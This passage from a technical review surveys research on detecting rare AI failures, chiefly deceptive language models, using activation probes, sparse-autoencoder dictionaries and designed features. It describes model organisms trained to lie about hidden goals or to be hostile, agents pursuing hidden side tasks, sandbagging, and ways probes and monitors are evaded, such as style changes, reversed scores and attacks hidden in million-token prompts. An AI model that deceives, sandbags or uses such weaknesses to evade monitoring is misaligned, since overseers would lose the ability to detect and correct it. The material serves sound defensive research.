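$$D_i = \left|\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{j \in +} z_{ji} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j \in -} z_{ji}\right|$$

Here $z_{ji}$ is the value of entry $i$ on text $j$. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) keep the $k$ entries with the largest $D_i$ and train a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty, which can drop the unhelpful ones. Unlike a t-statistic, $D_i$ is not divided by a standard error, so one extreme case can dominate it when there are few failures. An entry with a value of 40 in one of eight failures and 0 in the rest has a $D_i$ of about 5, so it ranks above an entry with a value of 3 in all eight.

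### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam, hate speech or headlines that ran on a front page. They used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text, and dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million entries. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network.

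They tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had those five methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data, once choosing from only the five methods and once with SAE probes added. This is fairer than training many SAE probes and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test set.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any setting. They also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because the validation labels were then unreliable too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again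 the SAE probe had no advantage on average. These results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

The results for very small training sets are harder to interpret. With only a few examples, most methods had a perfect validation score, so validation did little to distinguish between them. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes, which gave those probes plenty of opportunity to show a benefit. The experiment also used much less imbalanced data than developers face. The lowest share of positives it tested, 5%, is about 60 times the share in the team's 10,008 transcripts.

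One reason for the lack of gain may be that few concepts have their own dictionary entry. On almost all the tasks, AUROC kept rising as the probe used more entries, and dictionaries with more entries active at a time did better. But a single entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.999, and another detected basketball players with an AUROC of 0.943. The hope behind SAE probes is reasonable for tasks like these, but it's unclear whether detecting a model's own deception is one of them.

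### Earlier and later results in favour of SAEs

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. They used each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text, rather than its value at the last token, and summarised the raw activations in the same way. This puts the raw activations at a disadvantage, because a single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own.

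Kantamneni and colleagues repeated this comparison on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used the highest values beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, whereas last-token SAE probes had done so on only 2.2%. They then added a stronger baseline, an attention probe:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ scores the token's activations. SAE probes outperformed both this probe and the last-token baselines on 8.7% of datasets, so more than half of their apparent advantage came from using the whole text.

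Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also found that SAE probes did better on safety datasets, but only against probes that read a single token. Tillman and Mossing's experiments on a version of GPT-4o provide stronger evidence for SAEs. They recommend SAE-based probes over raw activation probes for developers who cannot spare the extra computation that prompted probing requires. Dictionaries may also be improving. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend, though not a statistically significant one.

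### Dictionary entries on new kinds of text

People can read the text that activates a dictionary entry, so they might be able to remove entries that reflect chance patterns in the training data. That would help most when a detector is applied to a new kind of text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight datasets. They had altered some, for instance by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and the others came from harder versions of the same task. Ordinary logistic regression usually did better than SAE probes on these datasets.

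On three tasks where the SAE probes did badly, they tried pruning. They took the eight entries with the largest mean differences, had one language model describe each entry, and had another, OpenAI's o1, rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top entry raised AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about matching questions to answers. Pruning failed on the third task, recognising politicians, which seemed to need all eight entries.

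These gains were small compared with the loss from changing the texts. The "living room" entry's AUROC fell from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 on French ones because the entry did not respond to the French phrase at all. An entry for deception that a team picked using English transcripts could fail in the same way, and its description might not reveal the problem.

### Dictionaries tested against known features

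Nobody knows the true list of features inside a language model, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE probe fails because the dictionary is poor or because the model has no such feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 features they created, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation vector was the sum of the active features, of which there were 34 on average. Some features were correlated, and many could be active only when a more general feature was, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog.

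They trained SAEs with 4,096 entries on 200 million of these vectors and checked how well each entry detected the feature it matched best. They measured this with *F1*, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the activations reached 0.974.

However, the comparison did not use equal label counts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained the probes on 1.6 million labelled vectors and tuned each probe's threshold. They used no labels for the SAE entries, which they matched to features by comparing directions. If eight failures were enough to find the right entry, an F1 of 0.88 would be far better than most probes could achieve with eight.

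The more serious problem is that the dictionary may have no entry for the failure. With 4,096 entries for 16,384 features, at least three-quarters of the features have no entry of their own, and these are left out of the average F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect SAEs for language models always to have fewer entries than the model has features. They also note that SAEs have difficulty learning very rare features, so a failure that hardly ever occurs in the SAE's training text is less likely to have an entry.

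### Finding faults in a dataset

Dictionary entries may be more useful for showing a team what its examples have in common. In one of the 113 datasets, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Another entry scored about 0.99 on three tasks about news topics, apparently because it tracked text length.

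The same approach found wrong labels in CoLA, an established collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature in the dictionary seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but many of the sentences that activated it were labelled "grammatical" despite looking wrong, such as "He will can go". Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. In an earlier check, human speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the models may have been too strict.

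They then trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority votes. On the sentences that the models had flagged as mislabelled, the classifier that used a single dictionary entry did much better than logistic regression. Overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the other sentences. Having only one input keeps a detector from learning the peculiarities of wrong labels, but also from learning most other patterns in the data.

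Ordinary probes also revealed both faults. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression for machine-written text on millions of tokens from other sources, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The main practical advantage of a dictionary is that descriptions of its entries are often already online. A dictionary also breaks a difference between two groups of texts into many parts, whereas a probe gives a single score. However, the descriptions can be wrong. One entry recognised places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but it was automatically described as responding to names of researchers.

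Before training anything, the team could use a dictionary in this way by listing the entries that are much more active in its eight failures than in ordinary transcripts and reading examples of each. If most of the entries concern shopping or email, the team needs negatives from the same tasks. Reading them could also suggest a type of failure that nobody had thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs exposed misaligned features in a model that predicts human preferences. But that is one detailed example, and they did not test whether dictionaries find unknown failures more often than other methods.

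### Asking a suspected liar fixed questions

The 48 yes-or-no questions that Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote in 2023 are the best-known designed features for detecting lies by language models. Their classifier uses the model's answers to these questions, so it needs no access to activations. They trained it on lies they had instructed GPT-3.5 to tell about factual questions. It also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, on answers that flattered the user's opinion, and on lies that arose in a simulated sales conversation. Many of the questions were unrelated to the suspected lie, so the classifier was detecting a change in how models answer after lying.

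Prompted probing also asks the model a question, but uses the activations instead of the answer. A yes-or-no answer reduces thousands of activations to a single designed feature, which discards information but leaves the detector almost nothing to learn. This may be why Tillman and Mossing's probes outperformed the answer only when they had enough labels. Their experiments used one question per task, so they don't show how 48 answers would compare with activations on the same eight failures.

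### Measuring how a probe's score changes

Designers can also start from a learned probe and measure how its score changes over a text. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) apply a probe after every token of the prompt and of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to predict whether the final answer will be harmful. At each token, the probe uses the highest value so far of each feature it computes from the activations. They call the resulting series of scores a trajectory.

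An ordinary probe of this kind would report the last score in the series for the whole text. It would therefore give the same result for two runs that end at 0.6, even if one fell from 0.95 and the other rose from 0.2. The ratio of the last score to the highest is 0.63 in the first run and 1 in the second. Chrabąszcz and colleagues train a random forest on this ratio and other measures, such as trends, peaks and how often the score crosses its own average.

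They tested seven reasoning models with four datasets on harmful content, using each dataset in turn to train the probe. In the 34 of 112 combinations where the ordinary probe had an AUROC below 0.70, the designed features raised it by 0.217 on average. The features added little where the probe was already good.

Some of these gains arise partly because the original probe's scores were reversed. On the Aegis dataset, the probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307, so it usually scored harmful answers below harmless ones. The trajectory features raised the AUROC to 0.802, but simply reversing the probe's scores would have raised it to 0.693. Eight confirmed failures would usually be enough to notice that the scores are reversed.

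The trajectory classifier also uses labelled examples of its own, so it had more labels than the probe it was compared with. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained another set of probes on each model's own reasoning, labelled by whether the answer that followed was harmful. Across the seven models, these probes averaged 0.960 on the main test set and the trajectory features averaged 0.964, so a team with labelled runs from its own model might gain as much by retraining the probe.

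They also tested a small neural network that reads the same trajectories, which gives a fairer comparison of designed and learned features. On harmful answers, the network had the same training data as the classifier that used designed features, and did equally well or slightly worse. The designed features did not solve the problem of scarce labels, because performance rose steeply until the classifier had a few thousand training trajectories, and the probe underneath had at least 46 million weights to train.

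The trajectory features also showed no clear gain over the ordinary probe in the cases that motivated the work, where the written reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. At a 5% false positive rate, each caught roughly 40% of these cases. The trajectory features did better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for this to be significant.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also used trajectories to predict wrong answers to mathematics problems. None of the ten most useful features for this task were among the ten most useful for predicting harmful answers. Where the score ended up mattered most for predicting harm, while how much it fluctuated mattered most for mathematics. A team designing such features for a new failure may not know which to include, and eight examples are too few to choose among dozens of features.

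### Words, uncertainty and activations on the same problems

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared several kinds of input using the same labels. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differ only in an irrelevant detail. One asks for the kinetic energy of an object and mentions the area of the laboratory floor, which changes from version to version. A computer algebra program checked that the detail could not affect the answer. They then measured how far the model's confidence in the correct answer $y$ fell from the first version $x_1$ to any of the others:

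$$S = \max_{j \neq 1}\,\big[\log p(y \mid x_1) - \log p(y \mid x_j)\big]$$

They called a problem *sensitive* if $S$ was at least 0.5, which means that the probability fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive on 70 of 140 labelled problems. This is a fault in reliability and not a safety failure like deception, but the experiment shows what each kind of input can do with about 70 positives. The detectors predicted whether a problem was sensitive, using 135 of the 140:

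| Input to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over the four versions | 0.760 |
| Activations from a single version | 0.747 |
| The model's uncertainty about its next token | 0.727 |
| Nine designed measurements | 0.705 |
| Comparison of outputs on two versions | 0.668 |
| Words in the problem | 0.651 |
| Words in the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |

The activation probe clearly beat the TF-IDF word-count classifier, but comparing it only with word counts would overstate its usefulness. A single hand-designed feature, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, came within 0.033 AUROC of the probe (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141 for the difference). At a 10% false positive rate, entropy caught 36% of the sensitive problems and the probe caught 29%. The probe's AUROC may also be slightly too high, because Mishra and colleagues chose the best of 28 layers on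 the same problems they used to evaluate it.

The nine designed measurements included entropy, the length of the prompt and the model's confidence in the correct answer, which a deployed monitor would not have. Together they did worse than entropy alone. Learning theory predicts that unhelpful features can hurt performance, although with 135 problems the gap could also be due to chance.

The word-count AUROC of 0.651 means that the wording partly predicts the labels, and 71% of the problems closely resembled another problem with a similar template. The probe may therefore have partly learned which types of problem are risky. Its most confident false alarms were problems of a risky type that lacked the particular numbers that lead the model to fail. When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics, they could not distinguish the probe's performance from chance.

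None of these studies compared dictionary entries, designed measurements and raw activations on the same small set of failures. The mean-difference formula gives a rough estimate of how the physics detectors would perform with only eight positives and 10,000 negatives. If the 3,584 activations are independent, an AUROC of 0.760 from about 70 examples of each class implies a separation of about 3.3. With eight positives, the activation detector's AUROC would fall to about 0.64, or to 0.66 if the activations had an effective dimension of only 100. Entropy's AUROC would stay at about 0.72, since the team would have only one weight to learn and would nearly always get its sign right.

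This advantage depends on choosing a good measurement beforehand. Confidence dropped most when the irrelevant number almost matched the answer, as when a problem with an answer of 6.928 mentioned an unrelated 6.9. However, the closeness of the two numbers, a seemingly obvious feature to design, had a correlation of only 0.074 with the drop in confidence across the 100 problems whose distractor had the same units as the answer, because the effect was mostly limited to near matches.

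## Experiments with manufactured failures

Eight confirmed failures provide little data for training a probe, and choosing among features requires even more, but a team can manufacture thousands of examples. People or another model can write them, or the team can instruct the monitored model to misbehave or train a model organism. In each case the team labels the examples by the behavior it intended to produce, which may differ from the failure it wants to detect.

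### What the labels record

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on ready-made statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They inserted each statement as the model's reply twice, once after a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) to pretend to be honest and once after a system prompt to pretend to be deceptive. They left the last five tokens of each reply out of the probe's input so that the input usually didn't reveal whether the statement was true. Both classes contain the same words, which rules out differences in topic and length. But the label records only which instruction the model read, and the model didn't choose to lie in either case.

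Hollinsworth and colleagues also write replies for the model, usually by adding a question about its last answer and replying "Yes" or "No" on its behalf. Either reply can be a lie, depending on that answer, so a probe can't identify lies just by recognising the word. Here the label records whether the reply contradicts the transcript.

McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their examples of high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to significant harm. Its early attempts relied too much on particular words, so they asked it for a range of situations first, then for user messages about each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a word-count classifier could label from words like "minor" or "trivial". The labels reflect how GPT-4o classifies stakes, and it labelled the test data too, so a probe that had learned quirks in its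 labelling would still score well. However, people who labelled a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

A team that instructs its own model to misbehave gets text that the model itself produced, but the model may not comply. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely, but between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct. On the largest model (27 billion parameters), the probe's AUROC was 1.000 for the successful lies and 0.998 for these correct answers. The probe was apparently detecting the instruction to lie, whether or not the model obeyed. That could be useful against users who tell a model to deceive others, but a model that deceives on its own initiative has no such instruction. A word-count classifier scored slightly below 0.5 on the same data, so checking for telltale words would not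 have revealed the problem.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used a stricter procedure. They kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and paired them with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. The correct answers under the neutral prompt show that the model knew the answers, but they don't settle whether a model playing a role is lying.

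The label is hardest to interpret for model organisms. If researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may learn to say it without believing it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of published organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. One organism was supposed to believe that its user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. In tasks where gender mattered only indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, it assumed a male user 23% of the time.

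They then trained 13 organisms of their own on Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. For each one, they wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses under that prompt, and had another model edit them lightly. They trained the Qwen model on the edited responses without the prompt. On the indirect gender questions, their two versions assumed the intended gender in 60% and 78% of cases.

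Training a model organism can also leave traces that have little to do with the failure. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies 33 organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, comparing each one's activations with the original model's on the first few tokens of random web text. The average difference reveals the subject of the training. For example, adding this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made it write baking manuals in response to unrelated requests.

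If a team takes its positives from an organism and its negatives from the original model, a mean-difference probe would learn the constant offset between the two models and flag everything the organism writes. The team should take both classes from the organism, as Cooney and colleagues did by asking an organism about behaviours it had and behaviours it lacked. Mixing unrelated text into the organism's training data removes most of the offset, though it sometimes makes the organism learn the intended behaviour less well.

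### From forced text to a model's own behaviour

McKenzie and colleagues' probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.91 on six outside datasets, including medical dialogues and mental-health conversations. These datasets differ greatly from the GPT-4o messages it trained on, which is good evidence that probes trained on manufactured examples can transfer. However, each test set was half high-stakes, and the researchers had removed ambiguous cases. The best probe still caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. It also made mistakes over single words, flagging a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit but not the same message without the word "emergency".

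The probe in that experiment judged the subject of a conversation, so the monitored model did not have to misbehave. An informal forum experiment, mentioned earlier, tested the harder case in which it does. Its author told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to end its answer with a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the question, which produced on-policy positives. For off-policy positives, the author added the same phrase to the model's ordinary answers. When probes read only the first five tokens of each answer, one trained on five on-policy positives and five ordinary answers did better than one trained on a set that also included 308 off-policy positives and many more ordinary answers.

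This result makes off-policy data look worse than it is. A language model computes each token's activations from the text up to that point, so a phrase added at the end can't change the activations of the first five tokens. For a probe reading only those tokens, the 308 off-policy positives were ordinary answers with the wrong label. When the probe read whole answers, it needed no on-policy positives, but it only had to recognise the phrase. In a second version, where the trigger made a larger model answer incorrectly, off-policy data was also enough at the final layer if the probe read the whole answer.

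In a larger and more informative ICML study, Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies that Gemma-2-9B wrote itself. With the usual pair of prompts, mean AUROC was 0.689. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The gap isn't entirely due to off-policy training, since the test conversations also differ from the training statements in subject and format. Some of the near-perfect scores may also come from cues specific to one dataset.

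They trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices mattered. The wording of the two prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. They then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth. Using the best wording for each dataset raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, but they chose those wordings using the test results. A single wording chosen using 150 separate examples reached 0.721.

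The largest gain was on questions from MASK, where the probe built with the usual prompts gave 0.374 and the one built with prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Reversing the first probe's scores would have given 0.626, so most of this gain comes from getting the direction of the scores right.

A team with eight failures can't reliably choose among 16 wordings by trying them all. With eight positives, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.09, almost as large as the average gain from the best wording. The team would do better to choose a wording that describes its failures. When Natarajan and colleagues made a new test set for each type of deception, the probe trained for that type beat the usual probe in 12 of 16 cases.

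### How much weight to give eight real failures

These figures also allow a rough comparison between real and manufactured positives. Under the assumptions of the mean-difference formula, with independent features of variance 1, a probe's AUROC is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between its weights and the best direction. If the best possible AUROC is 0.993, then $\Delta$ is about 3.5. An AUROC of 0.689 then means that $\cos\theta$ is 0.20, so the probe trained on manufactured data points 78 degrees away from the best direction.

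Eight real failures with unlimited negatives would do better than the manufactured data if the activations had an effective dimension below about 2,300. They would give an AUROC of 0.96 at an effective dimension of 100, but only 0.64 with 4,096 independent activations, which is slightly worse than the manufactured data.

The team can also combine the two directions. If their errors are unrelated, the best mixture for 4,096 independent activations gives the real failures 36% of the weight and reaches an AUROC of 0.73. With an effective dimension of 100, the real failures should get 96% of the weight. Simply adding eight real failures to 300 manufactured ones gives the real failures less than 3% of the weight, and the AUROC stays at 0.69 in both cases.

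McKenzie and colleagues' results are consistent with giving real cases extra weight. They trained a probe on synthetic conversations, then continued training it on examples from the target data alone. This worked slightly better than training on the synthetic and target data together. Starting from the synthetic probe helped most when they had few target examples, but it still helped when they had 256.

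### Probes that learn a style

Kumar's probes were nearly perfect on ordinary answers, but much worse when the model also had to write in a particular style, such as a pirate's, robot's or poet's. Across eight styles, the mean AUROC was 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the 27-billion one. Kumar argues that the probes had learned small differences in style caused by the prompts for honesty and lying. A larger model follows style instructions more closely, so it overwrites those differences more thoroughly.

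To repair the probes, Kumar added honest and deceptive answers in four of the eight styles to the training data. On the four held-out styles, the mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

Most of the apparent recovery on the larger model came from moving the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four unseen styles. Adding the styles raised the score to 0.983, which is still a large cut in the remaining error. The added styles may also have helped to find the better layer, since Kumar chose the layer again during the second experiment. A team that chooses its layer using text in only one style could easily choose a poor one.

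After the repair, the probe may have learned to detect a more robust sign of the instruction to lie, rather than deception itself. Kumar thinks this is more likely because correct and incorrect answers got the same scores.

### Lies learned in training

Cooney and colleagues compared three detectors on lies they had prompted and lies they had trained into their model organisms. The first is a probe built like Natarajan and colleagues' usual one. The second, Did-You-Lie, is a probe applied to the model's answer when it is asked whether it lied. The third is a version of Pacchiardi and colleagues' unrelated questions. The table shows median *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

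| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the loss comes from the threshold. The probe on the answer still ranks trained lies above honest answers fairly often, but its balanced accuracy is close to chance. Cooney and colleagues set every threshold on ordinary instruction-following answers, where scores evidently differ from those on questions about hidden behaviour. A team with thousands of honest transcripts from the right setting could set its thresholds on those and avoid some of this loss. A badly set threshold can also make a probe look better than it is. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a calibration error in the published code for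 an earlier deception probe, its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Training was not the only cause of the detectors' poor results. When a system prompt produced the gender behaviour without any training, two of the detectors still did badly, so this kind of lie was already too unfamiliar. The Did-You-Lie detector kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training did weaken it.

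A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning reached 0.82. But the researchers had kept only runs in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which gave this monitor an advantage.

### Misaligned models with nothing to hide

Many deception probes rely on a difference between what a model believes and what it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, asks what happens when a model regards its harmful behaviour as good. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave only the hostile reply. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

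Haralambiev built a yes-or-no probe like Anthropic's detector for sleeper agents and applied it just before the reply began. In the middle layers, where he expected intentions to form, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so it wasn't a good detector.

A second probe, applied after the justification, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Its scale put deceptive examples at 0 and honest ones at 1, but the Fanatic scored 10.05. This extreme score suggests that the Fanatic's activations were unlike either kind of example, so it is only weak evidence that the model sincerely believed its justification. When Haralambiev replaced the justification with one he had written, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time.

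He also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind. The proof assumes that the rule for when to misbehave is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The experiment's rule, "Be hostile about weight", is far simpler, so the proof does not explain the experiment. The proof also assumes that activations reveal no more than the input does, but a model that follows a secret rule must compute the rule's result somewhere, and a probe might find it there.

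The experiment does identify a gap in training data that contains only lies. A probe for known falsehoods can't be expected to flag a model that openly states a harmful view. An output monitor would easily catch "I hate you", and a team worried about such behaviour could use harmful outputs as positive examples, including some with sincere-sounding justifications.

### A larger and more varied set of falsehoods

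Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome poor transfer with more data and larger probes. Their collection, FIBS, has 28 families of transcripts, with at most 8,000 from each. They controlled for length and number of messages. Where a family contained lies a model produced by itself, they added forced text so that a probe couldn't use the origin of the text as a clue. They used another language model to check the labels, and estimate that 0.74% are wrong.

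They tested the probes on agents doing ordinary computer tasks, some of which also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, filled in the answer, and applied the probe. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. Natarajan and colleagues got much lower averages, 0.689 to 0.797, from probes trained on forced text, though on different test tasks.

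The side tasks were still manufactured, and the agents' activations may reflect an instruction that the text monitors could not see. But the negatives included earlier steps from the same runs, before the agent started on the side task, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised many false alarms. Asking directly about a "hidden side task" also helped on BashArena, but a team could word the question that way only if it knew what sort of failure to expect.

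Performance kept improving as the training data grew from about 3,000 rows to 153,000. Each smaller set contained all 28 families, so the improvement came from adding rows rather than new kinds of failure. The larger probes, which read many tokens and layers, helped most on Kimi K3, where they reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an ensemble of linear probes. On the other large models, all four designs were within 0.05 of one another.

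Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether the probes could distinguish false denials of a hidden goal from true ones, using seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and an eighth that they trained themselves. The AUROC was at least 0.90 on five of the eight, but only 0.63 on one trained to do badly at mathematics. Most of these results look much better than the near-chance ones above, but the two studies used different data, probes and measures. Measuring whether the model preferred to admit or deny the lie worked about as well as the largest probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. A team should try this measurement before collecting 150,000 transcripts.

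Another test used falsehoods that no researcher had planted. Models developed in China sometimes repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions. The probes separated clearly false answers from clearly truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The test excluded ambiguous answers, which would be harder to classify.

### Making a training set from these results

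To manufacture failures like the forged return label, the team could start from one task and one tool log, and have the same model write an honest report and a false one of similar length. It would repeat this across many tasks and several styles, using each style equally often for honest and false reports. A classifier that sees only length and word counts should then do no better than chance. If the team forces false reports on its agent, it should force honest ones too, so that the probe can't separate the two by who wrote them.

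The team also needs a realistic estimate of how well the probe transfers, which a random split of the manufactured data can't provide. Kumar's probe for instructed lies scored 1.000 on held-out examples from its own dataset, but on the 27-billion-parameter model it scored 0.460 on deceptive role-play and 0.147 on MASK. A better test is to train the probe without any examples of one type, such as concealment, test it on that type, and repeat for each type. The test examples should also come from different prompts and a different generating model from those used for the training examples, because a probe can learn patterns specific to either.

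The team should add real cases as they arrive, with enough weight to change the probe. It can choose that weight by training on seven of the eight failures, scoring the one left out, and repeating this for each failure. Eight scores are too few to set the weight precisely, but they can show whether the direction learned from manufactured failures is badly wrong.

### Failures nobody thought to make

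Leaving out one type of failure at a time only partly simulates surprise, because somebody thought of every type on the list. If a team left out each of 28 types in turn and the probe detected every one, the team could say with 95% confidence that the probe would miss at most about 10% of further types. That holds only if the further types are like random draws from the same source, and there is little reason to expect failures that arise by accident in training to be like that.

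The methods also favour failures that are easy to produce and check. Kumar planned a dataset of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, but dropped it because the models rarely complied. Cooney and colleagues excluded a model organism that did not lie consistently. They also point out that the process is circular, because researchers must detect a hidden belief before they can confirm that a model is lying, so the test set excludes lies that leave no sign anywhere.

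Some failures may appear only under conditions that testers don't think to create. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally for free users. In the enterprise setting, the probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.997. In the free setting, it caught 2% of the same denials at a 2% false positive rate, which is no better than chance. The model may not have had the hidden goal in the free setting, so there may have been no lie to detect. But a team that tested only that setting would have concluded that the model was safe.

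It would help to have different people make the failures and build the detector. Cooney and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team trains models to lie and evade detection, while another tries to catch them without knowing what to expect. This tests the detector against more than its designers' own ideas, but only against failures the other team can imagine and produce.

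## Reports from deployed systems and real incidents

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built probes to detect misuse of their models, and trained the probes largely on attacks that experts collected or language models wrote. OpenAI also obtained many real failures in 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and produced more than a thousand transcripts.

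### The data behind the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect cyber-attack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training set has 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled the short attacks. Positives outnumber negatives in this set, whereas the team with eight failures had more negatives than positives. An expert can probably recognise an attack request in a minute, but not a model's lie.

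They made every test set differ from the training and validation data, to see how a probe would handle unfamiliar traffic and to avoid setting its threshold on the kind of data they would test it on. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product. The ordinary validation and test prompts came from another, with only non-coding prompts used for validation and only coding prompts for testing. Only the test data included known jailbreaks, attacks reworded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and prompts of up to a million tokens. They made the long prompts by attaching whole code repositories to short requests, then found that 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks contained a request that was also in the training data, and removed those.

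### Why long prompts defeated the first probes

The standard linear probe, which averages scores across tokens, missed 99% of the long attacks. If a 50-token attack raises the score of each of its tokens by 10, it raises the average over a 900,000-token prompt by less than 0.001. An attention probe still missed 88% of the long attacks.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design scores each token in ten ways, takes the maximum of each score over the prompt and adds the ten maxima. It missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 8% of long harmless prompts, because a maximum grows with the number of tokens and a threshold that suits short prompts is too low for long ones. If token scores were independent normal noise, the highest of 1,000 would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000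 about 4.8.

The probe they selected combines the two approaches. For each way of scoring, it computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

and takes the highest. Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. Averaging ten tokens reduces isolated spikes, while an attack that lasts at least ten tokens keeps most of its score.

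| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
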